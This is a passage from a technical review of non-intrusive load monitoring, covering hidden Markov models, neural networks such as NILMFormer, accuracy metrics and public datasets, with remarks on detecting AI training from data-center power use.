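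Pihala's trial, in a large house in Helsinki, provides more detail on energy. A meter sent one reading a second to a laptop, and the software recorded steps above 50 watts, typically 300 to 500 a day. Pihala moved a portable meter from appliance to appliance and compared its readings with the software's estimates over periods of several days or more. The average daily error was 1.3% for the boiler, 6.1% for a coffee maker, 10.5% for a refrigerator, 24.8% for the clothes washer and 33% for the dishwasher.

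Most of the refrigerator's error seems to have come from nights when the boiler was drawing 10 kilowatts on each phase, which made small steps hard to detect. Pihala estimates that the smallest usable step is about 1% of the maximum load for a meter with 1% accuracy. At a data center that draws 100 megawatts, that would be about one megawatt.

Pihala also reports early results from the commercial American monitor, which several utilities were testing against separate appliance meters. The monitor's monthly energy totals were 95% to 97% accurate for water heaters and 85% to 90% accurate for refrigerators. For air-source heat pumps, accuracy was 92% in summer but 65% in the rest of the year. Each heat pump figure came from five or six customers.

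Monthly totals are an easier test than daily ones, because overestimates on some days cancel underestimates on others. For the Finnish coffee maker, the average daily error was 6.1%, but the error over the whole period was 0.4%. Estimates for washing machines were poor in both European trials. The utility Electricité de France used hidden Markov models, a statistical way to infer sequences of states, and underestimated washing machines' energy use in two French homes by 38% and 45%.

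### What steps cannot show

Some loads do not produce the steps the method needs, however good the detector is. Hart's dishwasher raised its power by about 250 watts over almost two minutes, six times in one wash. A step detector records each of these increases as a series of tiny rises or misses it. In 1984, Hart advised discarding periods of continuous change. Hart's bibliography lists a workshop paper from a decade later on three approaches to loads that vary continuously.

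The washing machine caused the opposite problem. Its agitator made the power jump up and down throughout the wash, so the detector recorded many steps although the machine had not changed state. Hart suggested measuring the size of this fluctuation between the larger steps and using it as a signature. This is closer to what an analyst needs for identifying AI training, where power also fluctuates with each iteration while the same activity continues.

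In Pihala's test house, an old freezer that had stopped cycling and a pump in the heating system both ran continuously. The software could not detect either, although together they used about 190 kilowatt-hours in June, or 29% of the house's consumption excluding the boiler. A television with a standby circuit is only partly detectable, since the meter registers the change when someone turns it on but not the power it draws when "off".

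Software can sometimes separate two appliances that switch at the same time. Hart's program checked whether an unfamiliar step could be the sum of two known ones, which worked 39 times in the 69-hour trial. In 38 of those cases, the two loads were the heating elements of one toaster oven. The software can also wait for the appliances to switch off. Two that start together will probably stop at different times, and the two falls will add up to the unexplained rise. But the sizes alone do not show which of the three steps was the combined one, because each equals the sum of the other two with the sign reversed. The software can determine this only if it recognizes two of the steps as belonging to known appliances. Hart thought that separating three or more simultaneous changes was possible in principle but not worth attempting.

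Faster readings reduce the number of these coincidences, but only up to a point. Most appliances take between 0.1 and 1 second to settle, and fans and refrigerators can take up to ten seconds. Two appliances that switch within that time blend together at any sampling rate. Hart therefore considered two to ten readings a second reasonable. The meter that Kimpson and colleagues expect at a data center would be at the top of that range.

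Hart's approach assumes that only a few loads change state in any short interval. AI training breaks this assumption for individual chips, because thousands of accelerators raise and lower their power together. An analyst looking for step changes in a data center's power use may therefore be able to detect a whole job starting or stopping, but not to track the individual chips running it.

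## Estimating appliance power with hidden Markov models and neural networks

Event matching interprets each step in the aggregate signal separately, so one wrong pairing can attribute a heater's energy to a kettle. Later methods compare explanations for a whole stretch of readings. Some use an explicit model of how appliances behave, but most recent ones train a neural network on recorded examples.

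### Appliances as hidden states

A hidden Markov model treats an appliance as moving between a few states, such as off and on, that the analyst cannot observe directly. Each state has a typical power draw. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance that the appliance moves from any state to any other between consecutive readings. The meter readings are evidence about the states. If a refrigerator draws about 140 watts when it runs, a reading of 135 watts fits "on" far better than "off". The model usually measures this fit with a bell curve centered on each state's typical power.

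Ghahramani and Jordan (1997), in *Factorial Hidden Markov Models*, set out the two assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple. The next state depends only on the current state, and each reading depends only on the state at that moment. The probability of a sequence of states s together with the readings y is then a product:

P(s, y) = P(s₁) · P(y₁ | s₁) · ∏ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) · P(yₜ | sₜ)

Here ∏ multiplies the terms for every reading after the first. The appliance's most likely history is the sequence of states that makes this product largest.

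Transition probabilities can help distinguish appliances that draw the same power. In an invented example, a kettle and a heater each draw 2,000 watts and are equally likely to switch on. The meter reports once a minute. In each minute while it is running, the kettle has a one-in-three chance of switching off, and the heater a one-in-thirty chance. The total rises by 2,000 watts, stays there for three readings, and falls. The probability of a run of that length is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.148, for the kettle and 29/30 × 29/30 × 1/30, or 0.031, for the heater, so the kettle is almost five times as likely. If the power had stayed up for 15 readings, the heater would have been about 18 times as likely. Pihala's tie-breaking rule, which tried the appliance with the shorter normal run first, used the same information more crudely.

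In the model, the next state depends only on the current one, so the model wrongly treats a kettle that has run for ten minutes as no more likely to switch off in the next minute than one that has just started. *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2012) describes a variant that models how long each state lasts, and uses household power data to show that this information is useful.

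### One chain per appliance

A factorial hidden Markov model gives each appliance its own chain of states. For Hart's house with sixteen on/off appliances, it needs sixteen transition tables of four numbers each. A single hidden Markov model of the whole house would need a state for each of the 65,536 combinations of appliances, and its transition table would have about 4.3 billion entries, far too many to estimate from data. Ghahramani and Jordan developed the factorial model for time series in general and tested it on the melody lines of Bach's chorales.

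Kolter and Jaakkola (2012), in *Approximate Inference in Additive Factorial HMMs with Application to Energy Disaggregation*, applied a version in which the outputs of the chains add up:

y(t) = Σ μᵢ(sᵢ(t)) + noise

Here sᵢ(t) is the state of appliance i at time t, and μᵢ(sᵢ(t)) is its typical power in that state. This is the household equation with each appliance limited to a few power levels and a set of probabilities for switching between them.

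The chains are independent until the analyst observes the total power. If the total is 2,000 watts and the kettle is on, for example, the heater is almost certainly off. Ghahramani and Jordan point out that the total therefore makes the chains depend on one another, so the analyst cannot estimate one appliance's state without considering the others.

It is reasonable to assume that household appliances run independently of one another, although someone making breakfast may well use the kettle and the toaster together. The assumption is poor for accelerators on the same training job, so a single Markov chain whose states are the activities of the whole site may suit a data center better.

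### Searching for the most likely history

The standard way to find the best sequence of states is the Viterbi algorithm. Pathuri-Bhuvana, in *Appliance Load Disaggregation based on Bayesian Sequence Estimation using Importance Sampling*, applies it to a household by treating each combination of appliance states as one "super state". At every reading, the algorithm calculates a score for each super state i:

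score(i, t) = ln P(yₜ | i) + max over j of [score(j, t−1) + ln P(i | j)]

The first term measures how well super state i fits the current reading. The second finds the best way to reach i from any super state j at the previous reading. Logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum. The algorithm also records which j gave the best result. After the last reading, it picks the super state with the highest score and follows these records back to the start to find the most likely history.

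The backward pass can change which appliance seems most likely. In the example with the kettle and the heater, the heater is about twice as likely as the kettle at the third reading, because long runs are normal for heaters. A program that had to name the appliance then, while it was still running, would have chosen the heater. Only the fall in power afterward shows that it was probably the kettle.

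Pathuri-Bhuvana tested the backward pass on two houses, one from each of two public datasets. With the best of three versions of the method, it raised the share of correctly identified appliance states from 82% to 90% in one house and from 86% to 90% in the other. It also delayed the results, since the program waited for 1,200 readings before running the backward pass. The test was easier than monitoring a real house because Pathuri-Bhuvana calculated each total by adding the recorded power of five appliances, so there were no unknown loads in the background.

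The Viterbi algorithm scales poorly because it compares every super state with every possible predecessor. The work per reading therefore grows with the square of the number of super states, which doubles with each on/off appliance. Ten such appliances have 1,024 super states, a number Pathuri-Bhuvana already considers demanding, and need about a million comparisons per reading. Sixteen need 4.3 billion. Appliances with several settings increase the number of super states faster, and the five appliances in each test house already had 216 or 288.

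Because the chains switch independently, a program can update them one at a time instead of all together. For sixteen on/off appliances, Ghahramani and Jordan's formula for an exact calculation of this kind gives about two million operations per reading. That is far fewer than updating all the chains together would take, but the number still more than doubles with each appliance added.

### Making the search affordable

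Kolter and Jaakkola accepted an approximate answer so that computing time would grow roughly in proportion to the number of appliances. They changed the factorial model in several ways, mostly by adding ideas from event matching.

Their method looks for one history that fits both the total and the changes between readings. A model of the total alone makes little direct use of the changes, and small errors in a model of the changes alone accumulate over time.

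It also allows at most one appliance to change state between two readings. Kolter and Jaakkola proved that, for independent appliances, the chance of breaking this rule over a given period is proportional to the interval between readings and grows with roughly the square of the number of appliances, so buildings with many loads need more frequent readings.

The last change deals with loads for which the analyst has no model. Kolter and Jaakkola added a generic signal that can take any value but is penalized whenever it changes, so it tends to stay flat for long periods, as the power use of many real appliances does. The penalty must be strong enough to keep the generic signal from absorbing all of the measured power, but weak enough to let the signal change.

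They tested the method on two weeks of data from one home, without telling the program what appliances the home contained. The program first collected stretches in which the power rose and later returned to its old level, and grouped similar ones together. This produced nine recurring patterns, each of which became a chain in the model. Of the energy the method assigned to particular circuits, 87% belonged there, and it found 60% of those circuits' energy. The corresponding figures for an older approximation were 36% and 45%. The older method solves for one chain at a time, so it often attributed part of the total power to the wrong appliance early on and could not correct the mistake later.

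Results varied widely between circuits. Of the energy that the method assigned to the washer and dryer circuit, 99% was correct. For the electronics circuit the figure was 42%, and the method found less than 1% of that circuit's energy. Kolter and Jaakkola traced the errors to appliances on different circuits with very similar signatures. Their way of finding patterns also worked only for appliances that run for fairly short periods. The patterns it found were unlabeled, so the researchers used measurements of the individual circuits to label them.

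In 2022, the conference that published this work gave Kolter and Jaakkola its Test of Time award. Other researchers have since found better approximations. *SDP Relaxation with Randomized Rounding for Energy Disaggregation* (2016) reports more accurate results than Kolter and Jaakkola's method on several measures.

Exact search is also more practical than one would expect from the worst case, because most transitions between super states never happen. *Viterbi algorithm with sparse transitions (VAST) for nonintrusive load monitoring* (2011) uses this to split up the search, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of appliances. Makonin's doctoral thesis (2014) presents a version of the Viterbi algorithm that works efficiently on tables of mostly zeros. It finds the exact answer and kept up with one reading a minute on an inexpensive processor of the kind built into household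 devices.

### From a window of readings to one appliance

An analyst using a hidden Markov model has to decide which kinds of behavior matter. The model describes an appliance by its power levels and its chances of switching between them, and leaves out most other details, such as the ramp in a washing machine's power as the drum spins faster. People can learn to recognize such patterns by eye. Kelly and Knottenbelt (2015) asked in *Neural NILM* whether a program could learn them from examples, as image-recognition software had recently begun to do with photographs.

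Researchers later applied deep neural networks to NILM, which pass their input through several layers of simple calculations. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Small networks had been proposed for NILM since 1994, but they had too few layers to build complex features from simple ones.

The input to each of Kelly and Knottenbelt's networks is a window of consecutive aggregate readings, six seconds apart. The target is the power of a single appliance over the same period, as recorded by a separate meter on that appliance. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared error:

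L = (1/W) · Σ (x̂ₜ − xₜ)²

Here W is the number of readings in the window, xₜ is the appliance's true power at reading t, and x̂ₜ is the network's estimate of it. Squaring makes one error of 1,000 watts count as much as 100 errors of 100 watts.

Kelly and Knottenbelt trained a separate network for each of five appliances, partly because different appliances need windows of different lengths. The kettle's window covered 13 minutes, and the dishwasher's covered two and a half hours. A window that is too short cuts off part of the run, but one that is too long can be just as harmful. One of the refrigerator networks learned nothing useful with a window of 1,024 readings (about 100 minutes) but worked well with 512.

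Most deep-learning methods still use separate networks for specific appliances, according to *Ask for Any Appliance* (2026), which proposes a single model that takes the appliance as a prompt. With separate networks, a company can add a new appliance without retraining the others. But the networks work independently, so nothing forces their estimates to add up to the meter reading, and two networks may both attribute the same 2,000-watt step to their own appliances. A factorial model avoids this because it fits all the appliances to the total at once.

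Kelly and Knottenbelt compared three designs:

- A denoising autoencoder treats the other appliances as noise on a recording. It compresses the window into a short code and then reconstructs a clean signal for the target appliance.
- A recurrent network reads the window one reading at a time and keeps a memory of what came before.
- A "rectangles" network outputs only three numbers, which are the start, the end and the average power of the appliance's first run in the window. For a run that starts one minute into a ten-minute window and ends one minute before its close, the correct times are 0.1 and 0.9.

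The rectangles network suits many practical uses, since an itemized bill does not require the exact shape of a wash cycle. It and the autoencoder did better than a basic factorial model on all five appliances in a house not used for training, though Kelly and Knottenbelt cautioned that better factorial models existed. The recurrent network did well on the kettle, refrigerator and microwave but poorly on the dishwasher and washing machine. A washing machine may go more than 1,000 readings between first heating its water and spinning, and the researchers suspected that this was too long for the network's memory.

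Kelly and Knottenbelt subtracted each window's average from its readings before passing the window to the network. This removes the always-on background, and in their early experiments it seemed to help networks generalize to new houses. But it discards information about absolute power, which hidden Markov models use. They did not scale each window separately, because the size of a step in watts helps identify the appliance.

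### Predicting only the midpoint

Kelly and Knottenbelt's first two designs are sequence-to-sequence networks, which turn a window of aggregate readings into an equally long window of estimates for one appliance. The windows overlap, so each moment gets many estimates, which the program averages. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence-to-point learning with neural networks for non-intrusive load monitoring*, argue that averaging blurs the sharp edges where an appliance switches and gives equal weight to good and bad estimates. Estimates near the end of a window tend to be bad because the network has readings on only one side of them.

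Their sequence-to-point network estimates the appliance's power only at the middle of the window, where it has about as much information from before as from after. The window contains 599 readings, almost exactly an hour at six-second intervals, and moves forward one reading for each new estimate. A day of readings requires 14,400 estimates, compared with about 8.3 million if the network estimated power at every position in every window.

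Zhang and colleagues train the network to maximize

L = Σ log P(x_mid | window)

where x_mid is the appliance's true power at the midpoint. If the errors follow a bell curve of constant width, this is the same as minimizing the squared error at that one point.

They also proved that an ideally trained sequence-to-point network estimates the midpoint at least as well as a sequence-to-sequence network with the same design. The first network is trained only for accuracy at the midpoint, while training the second has to balance accuracy at the midpoint against accuracy at 598 other positions, so the second can't do better at the midpoint. The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect training. It also compares single estimates, whereas a sequence-to-sequence program normally averages many.

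Zhang and colleagues reduced the average error in watts by 84% compared with Kelly and Knottenbelt's autoencoder. Their experiments support the use of midpoint estimates but suggest a smaller benefit than that figure. A sequence-to-sequence network with their deeper design and larger set of training windows reduced the error by 81%. Switching that network to midpoint estimates cut the remaining error by 14%, though the result for washing machines got worse.

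They also examined what the network had learned by altering a recording of a kettle and observing the activity in the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters along the window, so a filter that responds to a sudden rise can detect one anywhere in it. Some filters responded to the start and end of the kettle's run, and others also responded to its power. When the researchers removed the kettle or halved its power, the network's activity no longer indicated a kettle. When they made the run longer than eight minutes, the activity suggested that the run might be too long. The network had learned much the same signatures that earlier researchers had specified by hand.

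However, the network still detected a kettle when the kettle's power was doubled. Zhang and colleagues call this reasonable, but they describe kettles as drawing roughly 2,000 to 3,000 watts, and no ordinary kettle draws twice that. The network may have learned a minimum power for kettles but not a maximum, perhaps because little in a normal home draws more than a kettle. The examination covered only one simple appliance, so it does not show whether the network represents a dishwasher equally sensibly.

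Sequence-to-point networks are slow to run because they need a full calculation for every reading. *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring with Fully Convolutional Networks* (2018) presents a design that trains and predicts much faster while matching the best accuracy of its day. Researchers are still trying to shrink the networks used with meters that take infrequent readings, as in *Lightweight Low-Frequency Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Karhunen-Loève Feature Distillation* (2026).

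### Transformers and the drifting average

Each convolutional filter covers a short stretch of the signal, so a network needs many layers to connect events that are far apart. Attention connects them directly. For each position in the window, the network calculates how relevant every other position is and weights its information accordingly. An estimate for the spin phase of a washing machine can therefore draw on the heating phase an hour earlier. *Improving Non-Intrusive Load Disaggregation through an Attention-Based Deep Neural Network* (2019) added attention to a network that estimates an appliance's power and, in a separate branch, classifies its state. Piccialli and Sudoso found that attention helped the network locate switching events and periods of high power.

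Around 2020, researchers began using transformers, the attention-based networks behind modern language models, for NILM. The early versions handled long-range patterns well, but they shared a weakness with earlier networks, and *NILMFormer* (Petralia and Charpentier, 2025) aimed to fix it.

The weakness is that the average of the aggregate signal drifts. Readings from the same house may average 3,000 watts over a window when electric heating is running and 300 watts over a window in mild weather. A dishwasher adds the same power in both cases, but the network receives very different readings. Networks generally do worse when the overall level and spread of their inputs change.

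In forecasting, a common remedy for drift is to subtract each window's average, divide by its standard deviation, and reverse both operations on the output. This suits forecasting because tomorrow's total will probably be similar to today's, but it makes little sense for disaggregation. If a window averages 3,000 watts and the dishwasher is off throughout, the correct estimate is zero, but the reversal adds 3,000 watts to the network's output. To cancel that, the network would need the average, which the first step removed. When Petralia and Charpentier tried this remedy, it worked worse than doing nothing about the drift.

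NILMFormer still rescales each window, but it keeps the two numbers and uses them separately. It works in four steps:

1. It calculates the window's average μ and standard deviation σ, and replaces each reading x with (x − μ)/σ.
2. Convolutional layers extract local features, such as edges, from the rescaled readings. Separately, the network turns μ and σ into an extra element, or token, with the same format as the features for one reading.
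3. Attention layers process the readings and the extra token together, so information about the overall power level can affect the estimate for every reading.
4. The network calculates two new numbers, μ′ and σ′, from the extra token, and uses them to convert its output z into watts: z · σ′ + μ′.

The last step lets the network learn how an appliance's power relates to the level of the total, instead of assuming that the two are equal. Removing either the extra token or the learned conversion reduced accuracy. Kelly and Knottenbelt had avoided scaling windows separately because doing so hides how much the power changes. NILMFormer can scale them separately because the extra token restores that information.

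Attention by itself doesn't account for the order of the readings, so transformers need a code for each reading's position. NILMFormer derives the code from the minute, hour, day of the week and month, because people tend to run dishwashers after meals and charge cars at night. This worked significantly better than the usual codes, which give only a reading's place in the window. The published formula divides the hour by 23 rather than 24, so 11 p.m. and midnight get the same hour code. The first and last days of the week also share a code. Clock times would help less with a load that doesn't follow people's daily routines.

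NILMFormer is a sequence-to-sequence network, meaning it estimates the whole window at once. Petralia and Charpentier judged that estimating one point at a time would be too slow for the amount of data utilities now hold. Across four datasets, NILMFormer's average error was more than 15% lower than the next best method's. The main exception was the refrigerator, where a convolutional network did better. Petralia and Charpentier attribute this to rescaling, which makes the constant background, including the refrigerator, harder to isolate.

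The utility Electricité de France (EDF) was testing hidden Markov models on washing machines in the 1990s, and it now uses the neural network NILMFormer to show customers how much electricity their appliances consume. Every week, EDF runs a separate model for each type of appliance for about 3.6 million customers, which takes around 11 hours. The customers' meters report only every half hour, so the estimates cover loads such as heating, water heaters and electric cars.

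### Separately metered examples

All of these neural networks are trained with supervision, so every training window needs ground truth for the target appliance. After training, a new house needs only its ordinary meter.

Hidden Markov models usually need similar data. Pathuri-Bhuvana estimated each appliance's transition probabilities from 30% of its recorded measurements. Kolter and Jaakkola, however, needed separate measurements only to label and check the patterns they found.

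Even a long power record may cover only a few appliances. Kelly and Knottenbelt trained on 295 dishwasher runs from the UK-DALE dataset, but the runs came from only two dishwashers. Neither machine heated its water more than twice in a run. The dishwasher in the test house sometimes heated its water four times, and the autoencoder entirely missed the first two bursts of heating. Kelly and Knottenbelt concluded that networks need examples from hundreds or thousands of different appliances, and that more days of data from the same houses are a poor substitute.

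To get more training data, they generated half of their training windows by adding recorded appliance runs to empty windows at random positions. The target appliance had a 50% chance of appearing, and each of the other four had a 25% chance. Mixing these windows with real ones seemed to help the networks in unfamiliar houses, although random placement ignores habits such as making tea and toast together. Liu and Fan's more careful recent method takes a real window, keeps the power of all the target appliances exactly as recorded, and replaces the background.

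EDF had far more data than most researchers. One of its private datasets covers more than 350 French houses, with recordings that last almost four years on average. But the metering combined dishwashers, washing machines and dryers into a single series, so a network trained on the dataset can estimate only their total. EDF had electric car recordings from just 24 houses.

Training such a network to recognize AI workloads would require power recordings reliably labeled as training, inference or other work. Artificial mixing could produce more examples from a small collection, because power adds up in a data center as it does in a house, but it could not produce examples of hardware or software missing from the collection. The operators with the most varied recordings are also the ones a verifier would be checking.

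## Measuring accuracy on benchmarks and in the field

To score a disaggregation program, researchers run it on the aggregate signal and compare its estimate for each appliance with the ground truth. They usually summarize the comparison with one or two metrics, some of which can give a useless program an excellent score.

### What each score measures

Detection scores depend only on whether the program correctly identifies when an appliance is on or off. The evaluator picks a threshold, such as 50 watts for a refrigerator, and counts the appliance as on at every reading above it. The evaluator also applies a threshold to the program's estimates and compares the two results, which gives four counts. True positives (TP) are readings the program correctly reports as on, and false positives (FP) are those it wrongly reports as on. True negatives (TN) are readings it correctly reports as off,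 and false negatives (FN) are those it wrongly reports as off.

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Other scores compare power or energy. If yₜ is the appliance's true power at reading t, ŷₜ is the estimate and T is the number of readings, then:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) = (1/T) · Σ |ŷₜ − yₜ|
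- Error in total energy = |Σ ŷₜ − Σ yₜ| / Σ yₜ

Suppose that a 2,000-watt appliance is in use 1% of the time, or 100 readings out of 10,000. The table scores four invented programs.

| Program | Accuracy | F1 | MAE | Error in total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "off" | 99% | 0 | 20 W | 100% |
| Always answers 20 W, the true average | 99% | 0 | 39.6 W | 0% |
| Reports the right number of runs, all at the wrong times | 98% | 0 | 40 W | 0% |
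| Finds 90 of the 100 "on" readings and adds 60 false ones | 99.3% | 0.72 | 14 W | 50% |

Only the last program is useful, but its accuracy is close to the others' because the appliance is nearly always off. Its error in total energy is even larger than that of two programs that never find the appliance, because those two programs' errors cancel, as Pihala's did for the coffee maker.

The 2025 study *Edge-Optimized Deep Learning & Pattern Recognition Techniques for Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* treats F1 as the most important score because of this imbalance between "on" and "off" readings. But F1 ignores true negatives, so it does not give the false-alarm rate that a verifier would need. The last program in the table raises a false alarm at only 0.6% of the "off" readings, yet 40% of its "on" reports are wrong.

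Published results show the same disagreements between metrics. In *A Bayesian Optimization-Based AutoML Framework for Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*, Siavash and Moin (2026) ran eleven algorithms on UK-DALE. Combinatorial optimization, the search for a best-fitting mix of appliances that Pihala had argued against, was 95% accurate and had a mean absolute error of 224 watts. A sequence-to-point network was only three percentage points more accurate, but its mean absolute error was 8 watts.

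Mean absolute error can mislead too. *Lightweight Low-Frequency Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Karhunen-Loève Feature Distillation*, by Peeris, Thennakoon and colleagues, compared five networks on microwaves in the REDD dataset. One recurrent network had an F1 of zero and, averaged across the on and off states, classified 50% of readings correctly, as would a program that never detects a microwave. Its mean absolute error was 15.9 watts. The paper's own network had an F1 of 0.48 but a higher error, 18.5 watts.

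The match rate avoids several of these problems. It divides the energy on which the estimate and the truth overlap by the energy that either of them covers:

Match rate = Σ min(ŷₜ, yₜ) / Σ max(ŷₜ, yₜ)

The last program in the table has a match rate of 56%, and the other three score zero or close to it. Mayhorn, Sullivan and colleagues (2016) tested ten formulas for measuring accuracy, including the match rate, in *Load Disaggregation Technologies*, written for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. They corrupted real recordings of refrigerators, dryers and water heaters in twelve known ways, such as delaying the readings or deleting half of the events, and rated how well each formula reflected the damage. The match rate scored 35 out of 36, while R-squared, a common statistical measure of fit, scored 12. An advisory group of vendors, researchers and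 utilities agreed to adopt the match rate, but most academic work still reports mean absolute error and F1.

### The public recordings

Most researchers test on three public datasets. The counts in the table come from *NILMBench2026* (Kuloor, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of current methods.

| Dataset | Houses | Length of record | Loads metered per house | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
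| REDD (United States) | 6 | 3 to 19 days | 10 to 20 | Total every second, circuits about every 3 seconds |
| UK-DALE (Britain) | 5 | Up to 655 days | 5 to 54 | Appliances every 6 seconds, total at up to 16 kHz |
| REFIT (Britain) | 20 | 2 years | 9 to 21 | Every 8 seconds |

REDD, UK-DALE and REFIT together cover 31 houses in two countries. The usable record is often shorter than the stated recording period. Petralia and Charpentier put the average at 223 days per house for UK-DALE and 150 for REFIT. REDD, recorded in 2011, has long gaps, and its sixth house has no data for the weeks that Kuloor and colleagues use for training.

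Much larger collections exist, but researchers cannot easily use them. For example, Kuloor and colleagues left out Pecan Street, a Texas project that has metered more than 1,000 buildings, because the full dataset is not free. They also left out four datasets that each cover only one building and so can't show whether a method works in others.

Only two of UK-DALE's five houses contain all five of the appliances that researchers usually test. Petralia and Charpentier therefore trained on the other four houses and tested on house 2, as did Peeris and colleagues. A good score on "unseen" UK-DALE data often shows only that a model works on one household's kettle, refrigerator and washing machine.

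### Current scores by appliance

Kuloor and colleagues ran sixteen methods through the same software, on the same houses and dates, and gave each 20 attempts to find good settings. One of the sixteen is a baseline that predicts the appliance's average power at every reading. The first two columns of scores below come from their simplest test, which trains a method on 30 days from UK-DALE house 1 and tests it on another week from the same house, with one reading a minute. The other two columns come from house 2, which supplied no training data. Peeris and colleagues compared five networks on house 2 using ten-second readings, and Petralia and Charpentier compared eleven using one-minute readings. The match rates in the table are for windows of 256 readings. With windows of 128, the best match rate was higher for kettles (71%) and microwaves (22%).

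| Appliance | MAE of the average-power baseline, same house | Lowest MAE, same house | Best F1, unseen house | Best match rate with 256-reading windows, unseen house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 42.9 W | 13.5 W | 0.95 | 49% |
| Kettle | 34.5 W | 5.8 W | 0.96 | 66% |
| Microwave | 11.2 W | 4.7 W | 0.74 | 17% |
| Washing machine | 49.4 W | 3.0 W | 0.28 | 36% |
| Dishwasher | Not reported | Not reported | 0.56 | 63% |

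The table overstates typical accuracy because it gives only the best network for each appliance. No network was best for every appliance, and a user has to choose one without knowing the appliances' actual power use. Some networks did worse than the baseline. One recurrent network with attention had an error of 45.9 watts on kettles.

Kettles score well on every measure because they draw more power than almost anything else in a British house and switch on and off in single steps. But they run for only a few minutes, so accuracy falls when readings are infrequent. A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes adds 400 watts to a 15-minute average, and with readings 15 minutes apart, the lowest error in Kuloor and colleagues' test rose from 5.8 to 13.5 watts.

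Refrigerators have a high F1 for a different reason. Nearly every house has one, and it switches on and off all day, so networks have many training examples and the "on" state is common. But the step in power when a refrigerator switches on is small and easily lost among other loads. The F1 of 0.95 comes from a test in which the total contained only the five target appliances. When Petralia and Charpentier used the real meter total, the best network in their test matched only about half of the refrigerator's energy.

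The microwave's error of 4.7 watts is unimpressive because a microwave is rarely on. In the invented example, always answering with the average gave about twice the error of always answering "off", and that holds for any appliance that is rarely on. The always-average baseline had an error of 11.2 watts on the microwave, which suggests that "off" would have scored between 5 and 6 watts, only slightly worse than the best network. Microwave runs are also short and irregular. Networks that decide separately whether the appliance is on, and multiply their power estimate by that decision, tend to do better because they output zero the rest of the time instead of a few stray watts.

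Washing machines show the widest gap between scores. A network trained on a particular machine can follow its cycle closely, as the error of 3.0 watts indicates, but the best F1 on an unfamiliar machine was 0.28. The threshold is probably part of the reason. Peeris and colleagues count a washing machine as on whenever it draws more than 20 watts, which includes the long stretches when the drum turns at low power. A network can therefore detect the short bursts of heating that use most of the energy and still be wrong about most of the cycle.

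Errors in watts are not comparable between appliances. Petralia and Charpentier's network had an error of 88 watts on water heaters in EDF's data, nine times its error on microwaves in UK-DALE, but its match rate was higher for the water heaters (69%) than for the microwaves (14%).

### Why published scores disagree

The three comparisons all include NILMFormer and all test it on UK-DALE, but they give different results.

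| Appliance | Kuloor and colleagues: house 1, also used for training | Petralia and Charpentier: unseen house 2, real meter total | Peeris and colleagues: unseen house 2, total of five appliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 14.2 W | 33.1 W | 11.3 W |
| Kettle | 5.8 W | 9.8 W | 3.0 W |
| Microwave | 4.7 W | 9.5 W | 5.9 W |
| Washing machine | 3.0 W | 10.6 W | 9.1 W |

The figures in the middle column are averages over three window lengths. A reader who compared the refrigerator figures from two papers could conclude that one method was three times as good as another, when both papers used the same method.

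Some of the difference comes from how researchers split the data between training and testing. Testing a model on later weeks from a house it was trained on is much easier than testing it on a new house, and papers do not always make clear which test produced their headline figures. Kuloor and colleagues describe their same-house test as a best case, and most of their methods failed in buildings whose appliances drew power in unfamiliar ways.

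Removing unmetered loads probably matters more for the refrigerator. Like Pathuri-Bhuvana, Peeris and colleagues added up the separate meters on five appliances instead of using the house's meter reading, which removes most of the noise. This is a fair way to compare networks, but the scores are weak evidence of how the networks would perform on a real meter. Peeris and colleagues also used readings six times as frequent as Petralia and Charpentier's, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from each change.

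Researchers also discard or repair data before they test. Petralia and Charpentier filled gaps of up to three minutes in the UK-DALE data by repeating the last reading, dropped any window still missing a value, and cut off readings above 6,000 watts. Kuloor and colleagues chose houses and dates for their long, consistent records and good labels. These steps are reasonable, because nobody can score an estimate against a missing measurement, but a monitor in the field has to produce an answer even when its meter fails.

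F1 depends on the power threshold above which an appliance counts as on. When Kuloor and colleagues raised and lowered their thresholds by 20%, F1 moved by 0.05 on average, though the ranking of the methods hardly changed. Peeris and colleagues set the kettle's threshold at 2,000 watts and replaced any estimate below it with zero, so an estimate of 1,900 watts for a running kettle would count as a miss and also increase the error in watts. Liu and Fan's network instead estimates the probability that an appliance is on, and they count it as on above 0.3. Their test windows also overlap, so most readings count six times.

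Implementation also affects accuracy. Both 2026 comparisons tested networks based on BERT, a transformer design from language processing. Kuloor and colleagues' version had an error of 32.6 watts on kettles, hardly better than the baseline. The version that Peeris and colleagues tested had an error of 6.0 watts and ranked second of five. The comparisons used different houses, but their code and training probably differed too.

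The Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring Toolkit (NILMTK), released in 2014, is open-source software that converts public datasets to one format and calculates scores in one way. It came with two reference methods, and a 2019 extension raised that to nine and added tests on unseen buildings. The toolkit became the field's standard framework, but it depended on versions of Python and TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, that later went out of use. Kuloor and colleagues had to rewrite the older methods in a newer library before they could compare them with recent ones, and they packaged the result with fixed versions of all the software it needs.

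Shared software cannot restore data missing from the recordings, however. Rotating the houses between training and testing would have shown how much a score depends on the choice of test house, but gaps in REDD prevented this, so Kuloor and colleagues used one fixed split. They also describe training on 30 days from a REDD house, but their table lists no more than 19 days for any REDD house, so the 30 days presumably include gaps.

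### Independent tests of commercial products

Companies were selling disaggregation to utilities and homeowners by the early 2010s, and buyers wanted to know whether it worked. In a literature review for PNNL, *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring Assessment*, Butner, Reid and colleagues (2013) found no consistent way of measuring the products' accuracy.

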